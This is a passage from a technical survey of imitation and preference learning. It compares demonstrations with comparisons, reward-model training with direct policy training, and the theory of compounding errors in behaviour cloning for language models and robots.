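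Replacing half of the demonstrations with failures seriously hurt performance on Half Cheetah and Ant. These failures came from policies meant to do as badly as possible, so they probably had little in common with the mistakes of a robot that is learning to run. Combining demonstrations with failures scored highest on Cliff Walking, where the worst behaviour is to walk off the cliff, which a learner also does by accident. Brown and colleagues left out runs with extremely low scores on this task, removing three of the 16 that used only demonstrations and none that combined demonstrations with failures. The averages therefore understate the benefit of failures.

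### Joint training for language models

Developers of language models usually fine-tune on demonstrations first and then train the reward model on comparisons alone. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, fit one reward to both kinds of data. Their method, AIHF, maximises

α · (log-probability of the demonstrations under the best policy for r) + (log-probability of the comparisons under r),

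where α sets the weight of the demonstrations. Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the reward. As in RARO, the demonstrations raise the scores of expert answers and lower those of the policy's own answers.

Suppose a question has two equally good answers, A and B. The table shows how often each method would give answer A. The first two rows come from Li and colleagues, and the third follows from the same formulas.

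| Demonstrations of A and B | Comparisons won by A and B | Fine-tuning alone | Two stages | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 6 and 4 | 50% | 60% | 51% |
| 6 and 4 | 50 and 50 | 60% | 60% | 51% |
| 60 and 40 | 6 and 4 | 60% | 69% | 60% |

Joint training pools all 110 choices, so a chance imbalance in the smaller set has little effect. The two-stage method multiplies the probabilities from the two sources regardless of how much data each one has. In the third row, its result is further from an even split than the result from either source alone.

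Each demonstration counts as much as a comparison here because both are choices between the same two answers. With a thousand possible answers, a demonstration is a choice among all of them and can provide about 10 bits of information, while a comparison can provide at most one bit. However, much of the information in a demonstration may be about wording rather than quality.

On three simulated robot tasks, Li and colleagues combined high-quality demonstrations with comparisons between worse attempts, and AIHF clearly outperformed the two-stage method. They also trained two small language models, with 160 million and 1 billion parameters, on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. AIHF eventually scored higher at both sizes, and it kept the larger model closer to its starting point than two-stage training did. However, the demonstrations were the 10,000 answers rated highest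 by the same reward model that scored the final answers. This favours a method that gives demonstrations more influence.

### Accepted answers, rejected answers or both

Some feedback marks single answers as accepted or rejected, without pairing or grading them. In *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) derive one training objective for accepted answers and another for rejected ones. The answers come from the reference policy π_ref, and the ideal new policy is π_ref with the rejected answers removed.

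Suppose π_ref gives answer A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and only C is bad. The ideal policy gives A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%.

- **Accepted only:** training maximises the log-probability of accepted answers, as SFT does. If the accepted examples happen to include only A, the policy learns to give A every time and loses B.
- **Rejected only:** training maximises −log π(C) − β · KL(π_ref ‖ π). The first term lowers the probability of C, and the second keeps the policy close to π_ref.
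- **Both:** training combines the two objectives, with a weight for each.

The KL term is essential when all the examples are rejected. Without it, the policy could move the probability it takes from C to any answer, including ones nobody has judged. The first term also has no maximum, because −log π(C) grows without limit as the probability of C approaches zero. In this example, β = 5 gives exactly the ideal policy, while β = 10 leaves C with 11%. If β is below 5, training never stops pushing C down.

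Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested the method on mathematical test functions, control tasks and language models. They found that a policy can learn stably from rejected examples alone if the KL term is present, and from accepted examples alone without it. Learning from rejected answers works here because π_ref already gives good answers sometimes. If it never does, removing its mistakes can't produce a good answer, and the model needs demonstrations.

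### What comparisons cost

The main objections to comparisons are that collecting them takes work, that raters make mistakes, and that raters judge only the behaviour they are shown. The T-REX experiments illustrate all three.

Ranking 12 recordings takes at most 66 comparisons. Brown and colleagues contrast this figure for their method, T-REX, with the roughly 3,400 comparisons that an earlier method used during training alongside demonstrations. But the T-REX figure assumes a reliable judge. When Brown and colleagues collected six judgements per pair from crowdworkers, or at least 396 per game, the majority was still wrong on 12% to 41% of the pairs that had a majority. In a separate test on Hopper, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs.

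The earlier method also collected comparisons of new behaviour as the policy improved, while T-REX used only the original demonstrations. The earlier method scored higher in four of the seven games both were tested on, including Hero, where it scored 35,000 and T-REX scored zero. However, the earlier method had much better demonstrations, so the extra comparisons may not explain the difference.

LEOPARD's results give a rough estimate of how many comparisons match one demonstration. On Half Cheetah, 512 comparisons trained about as good a policy as eight demonstrations, or 64 comparisons per demonstration. On Ant, even 128 per demonstration weren't enough to match the demonstrations. At the Half Cheetah rate, if a comparison takes 15 seconds, a demonstration takes less time than the equivalent comparisons if someone can record it in under 16 minutes, as they can for many robot tasks. For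 a mathematical proof that takes eight hours to write, comparisons would take less time if each took under seven and a half minutes.

These rates come from simulated raters and nearly expert demonstrators. Brown, Ek and Mullins based the amount of each kind of feedback on how much LEOPARD needed to perform moderately well, not on how long people would take to provide it. A fair test would give people the same number of hours for each kind of feedback, and neither the LEOPARD nor the AIHF experiments did this.

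## Reward model or direct training on the same data

An engineer with a fixed set of demonstrations or comparisons can train the policy on them directly, or first train a reward model and then train the policy on its scores. Using a reward model takes more computation, and the policy can exploit the model's errors. PARED and RARO still beat SFT in several tests that used the same demonstrations. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why training a reward model first would ever work better.

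### No new information about what people want

According to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, nothing computed from a dataset can contain more information about a question than the dataset does. If 1,000 comparisons show that readers prefer short summaries, a reward model trained on them can at best preserve that information.

Sampling new summaries from the policy doesn't add any human judgments, because the reward model scores them instead of a reader, and those scores are derived from the same 1,000 comparisons.

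### When both routes lead to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes can even end at exactly the same policy. They use the fact that any policy π doubles as a reward model that scores an answer by log π(y|x). Their theorem has three conditions:

- The reward model can represent the scores that some available policy would produce, and no others.
- Both kinds of training find the exact optimum.
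- Reinforcement learning maximises the reward plus a bonus for randomness, with no reference policy.

Suppose the policy that best fits some comparisons gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A reward model trained with the same loss must then give them rewards equal to the logarithms of these probabilities: −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. With the bonus for randomness, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward, so reinforcement learning only undoes the logarithm and returns to 60%, 30% and 10%.

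With a reference policy, the same reasoning makes the longer route equivalent to DPO, as long as the available policies include the ideal solutions.

A related result holds for demonstrations. If SPIN uses a linear loss instead of the usual logistic one, its average update is identical to SFT's. SPIN also lowers the probability of the policy's own answers, but these updates cancel on average because the probabilities always sum to one.

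### A gap that the theorem doesn't predict

In practice, the longer route often does better. Swamy and colleagues tested this on summaries of forum posts, using Pythia language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and about 93,000 human comparisons. They trained the policy in two ways:

- **Offline:** DPO trained the policy directly on the human comparisons.
- **Online:** the same comparisons trained a reward model, starting from the same SFT model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy to prefer the top one to the bottom one.

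The online and offline versions used the same optimiser, settings and number of updates. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whether training used all the comparisons or only a fraction. Online training also improved a policy that had already been trained with offline DPO, without new human judgements.

The researchers considered several explanations.

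| Possible reason for the gap | Evidence against it as the full explanation |
|---|---|
| The policy's own samples are especially useful | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the old data |
| Online training keeps the policy closer to the reference | Both versions had the same penalty, and the gap remained |
| Extra samples make the optimum easier to find | Nearly tripling the training set with new prompts barely helped |
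| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still helped when all the data came from one policy |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | They also did better on familiar kinds of answers, which still needs explaining |

Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that these factors may contribute. For example, even if the first objection is right that no new information is added, training on the policy's current mistakes could still help in practice.

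### Checking can be simpler than producing

They favour the explanation that a rule for judging answers can be simpler than a rule for producing them, and so easier to learn from limited data. Ng and Russell made a similar argument for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000.

There can be far fewer candidate rewards than candidate policies. For example, a robot might have to find a charging dock on a floor of 100 squares, with walls between some of them, and get a reward of 1 for stopping at the dock. The dock could be in any square, so there are 100 candidate rewards. A policy has to choose one of four directions in each of the other 99 squares, so there are 4⁹⁹ candidate policies, or about 4 × 10⁵⁹.

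One successful run is enough to identify the reward, because it ends at the dock. But it shows the right direction only in the squares the robot crossed. With the reward and a map of the walls, the robot can work out the direction in every other square without more data.

Most of the 4⁹⁹ policies aren't optimal for any dock position. If direct training could search only the policies that are optimal for one of the 100 rewards, it would have the same advantage. Swamy and colleagues prove a general version of this, but the only practical way they know to impose the restriction is to learn a reward and then run reinforcement learning on it.

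This is consistent with the data processing inequality because the extra help comes from the assumption that the reward is simple, which isn't in the data. In the summary experiment, the reward model and the policy were networks of almost the same size, so neither was chosen from a smaller set of functions. The explanation also requires that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complex ones, which often seems to be true.

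There is some evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. When reward models picked the best of several summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

### Removing the difference

If this explanation is right, online training should stop helping when checking an output is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

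The first experiment made summaries easier to produce by limiting them to two words. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. With these short summaries, online training after offline DPO raised the win rate by only about 1 percentage point.

They then made checking harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference. To score a summary perfectly, a reward model would have to know the reference, and then it could just output it. Online training didn't improve the score. A second round of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy hadn't reached its limit.

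Both results fit the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement by any method. The ROUGE-L reward may have been too hard to learn, and training on an inaccurate reward model probably wouldn't help.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, also question part of the explanation. They compared explicit reward models, which have a separate output for the score, with implicit ones, which compute the score from a policy's probabilities. Even with the same data, loss and language model, the implicit ones tend to generalise worse. Razin and colleagues present evidence against the idea that this is because an implicit reward model must also be able to produce answers. If they are right, separate reward models may have been more accurate in the summary experiment because of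 how they compute the score, not because judging is a simpler task.

### From comparisons to demonstrations

The summary experiment used preference comparisons, so every training pair included a worse answer. The information argument applies equally to demonstrations. The equivalence also has a counterpart for demonstrations, which is the result that SFT is a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

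The argument from simplicity is harder to apply to positive-only data. When a reward model is trained on demonstrations alone, the simplest rule that fits the data is to accept every answer. When the policy's own answers are added as negatives, the simplest rule may be to recognise who wrote the answer. A preference for simple rules then makes the reward model worse.

The learner could identify the dock from the robot's single run only because it already knew that the reward was for stopping at one particular square. Demonstrations can support a simple reward when the learner has such knowledge, as Bou and colleagues' judges did from their instructions.

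Results with demonstrations are broadly consistent with the idea that a reward model helps more when answers are harder to produce than to check. RARO beat SFT on number puzzles, where checking an expression is much easier than finding one. SFT did best at counting the atoms in a molecule, where checking a count takes about as much work as making one. But RARO's lead also reflects the benefit of reasoning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

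### How a clone's mistakes multiply

Another argument against copying is that a clone's losses can grow with the square of the number of steps in the task, as Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*.

Suppose a clone makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations that the expert encountered. One mistake can take it into a situation that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it then fails at every remaining step. The probability that it has gone wrong by step t is at most tε. If each failed step costs 1, the expected cost over T steps is at most

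ε + 2ε + 3ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2,

which is never more than T²ε. The table compares this worst case with a task in which mistakes have no later effect.

| Steps | Error rate per step | Cost if mistakes have no later effect | Cost if the first mistake ruins the rest | Limit of T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 37 | 100 |

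Doubling the length of a task almost quadruples the number of steps a cloned policy can lose in the worst case. A cloned policy that chooses correctly 99% of the time can lose more than a third of the steps in a 100-step task.

This can also happen in text. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a model predicts a sequence one item at a time. If the model errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item, it can make about 29 mistakes in 100 items when it must use its own previous output.

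Many mistakes are less damaging because the expert could recover from them. Let u be the most a single mistake would add to the total loss if the expert took over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the total loss is at most uTε. With u = 3 and a 1% error rate, the bound is 3 for a 100-step task. But here ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, and ordinary demonstrations don't show what to do there.

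Their algorithm, DAgger, collects the missing examples:

1. The current policy attempts the task.
2. The expert gives the right action for each situation that the policy reached.
3. Training fits a new policy to all the examples so far, and the process repeats.

DAgger needs no reward model, but it needs an expert who can keep answering questions.

### When the length of the task doesn't matter

The classical theorem takes the per-step error rate as given. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster et al., 2024) instead studies how well a clone performs after training on n complete demonstrations with log loss, the loss used in SFT.

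A simple case shows why the length of the task may not matter. Suppose there are 1,000 deterministic candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. The loss is infinite for any policy that contradicts a demonstrated action, so training keeps only policies that match every demonstration from start to finish. A policy that departs from the expert's behaviour in 1% of runs has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, chance of matching 1,000 demonstrations. Even with 1,000 candidates, the probability that any policy this bad survives is below 5%.

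So the clone very probably behaves exactly like the expert in at least 99% of runs, whether a run has 10 steps or 10,000. The classical theorem still holds, but making a mistake in 1% of runs is much less serious than making one in 1% of steps.

The same idea works for policies that choose at random, because the log-probabilities of the steps add up to the log-probability of the whole run. Log loss therefore treats a run as a single long answer. Cloning avoids any growth with task length under these conditions:

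- The demonstrations are independent, complete runs.
- The candidate policies include the expert's.
- Training finds the exact minimum of the log loss.
- The difficulty of learning the policy doesn't grow with the number of steps, for example because one network chooses every action.
- The total reward has a fixed range, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure.

If the task instead gives a reward of up to 1 at every step, the possible loss grows in proportion to T, which is still much better than T². If each step needs a separately learned policy, the loss can grow with T² again. When the expert's choices are random, the loss also shrinks more slowly with the number of demonstrations n, in general like 1/√n instead of 1/n.

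These conditions suit language models better than robots, since a language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens and uses the same network at every step. But Zeng and colleagues point out that training a neural network isn't guaranteed to reach an exact minimum, and they know of no study of how the remaining error affects performance. Foster's result therefore weakens the case for using a reward model merely because a task is long, but it doesn't show that ordinary SFT is safe on long tasks.

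### Continuous actions

A robot's action may be a steering angle or a force, which can take any value in a range. A clone can get very close to the expert's angle but will almost never match it exactly, so the argument about matching whole runs doesn't apply. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a clone's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task in this setting. If a deviation grows by 10% at every step, an error of a hundredth of a millimetre becomes about 14 centimetres after 100 steps.

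This can happen even when the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out both when the robot does nothing and when the expert is in control. In the proof, the demonstrations fit two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections work in its own system but amplify errors in the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't copy either expert. A learner that copies the demonstrations closely must therefore risk making one of the systems unstable.

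The result covers any method that learns only from the expert's recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without practice, so a reward model alone does not solve the problem. However, the theorem for stable systems assumes a policy that responds smoothly to the current situation and has the same amount of randomness everywhere. Policies without these restrictions can avoid the problem, and so can ordinary cloning if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations.

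Simchowitz and colleagues tested several policies on a difficult simulated system. Ordinary cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, did better, and it improved further when it executed four or eight actions at a time without new observations in between. But sending random commands, or none at all, eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

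Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that, if a system is stable without feedback, executing long enough sequences of actions at a time prevents errors from growing exponentially. Small errors have time to die out before the policy reacts to them.

If the system isn't stable on its own, no method trained on ordinary expert recordings can always prevent errors from growing exponentially. Zhang and colleagues show that adding random noise to the expert's actions during some recordings can solve this, because the recordings then show how the expert corrects small deviations. On a simulated running robot, adding enough noise worked about as well as methods that consult the expert repeatedly. An engineer has to plan for the noise before collecting the data, but needs neither a reward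 model nor further help from the expert.

### What practice adds

The data processing inequality limits what a learner can find out about people's wishes, but practice can still teach it about the world. A robot that pushes a cup and sees it fall over learns something that may not be in any demonstration. The exponential growth in the theorem for stable systems depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds to its actions, and practice can reveal this.

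A language model has nothing of this kind to learn when it writes ordinary text, but when it runs code or uses a website it is more like the robot, because it can't always predict how the program or site will respond.

Practice matters most when the learner can't fully copy the expert. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can't recognise hand signals that the human driver could at a junction. Suppose the driver went ahead on the 80% of occasions when a police officer waved, and waited on the other 20%. A clone that can't recognise the signals would go ahead 80% of the time whether or not the officer waved, so it would go when it should wait on 16% of all occasions, and wait when it could go on another 16%.

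Cloning doesn't teach the car that going at the wrong time is a worse mistake than waiting. Training in a simulator could, because waiting there delays the car by a few seconds, while going at the wrong time can cause a crash. Even a reward that only measures resemblance to the demonstrations could favour waiting, since no expert recording contains a crash.

Some methods start the robot's practice attempts from situations in the demonstrations. This can greatly reduce the exploration needed, but it works less well when the robot can't reach those situations by itself. For example, a humanoid might learn to finish a backflip from halfway without being able to start one. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues found in simulated control tasks that starting some attempts from situations in other recordings, including imperfect ones, helped if those recordings better covered what the robot could do.
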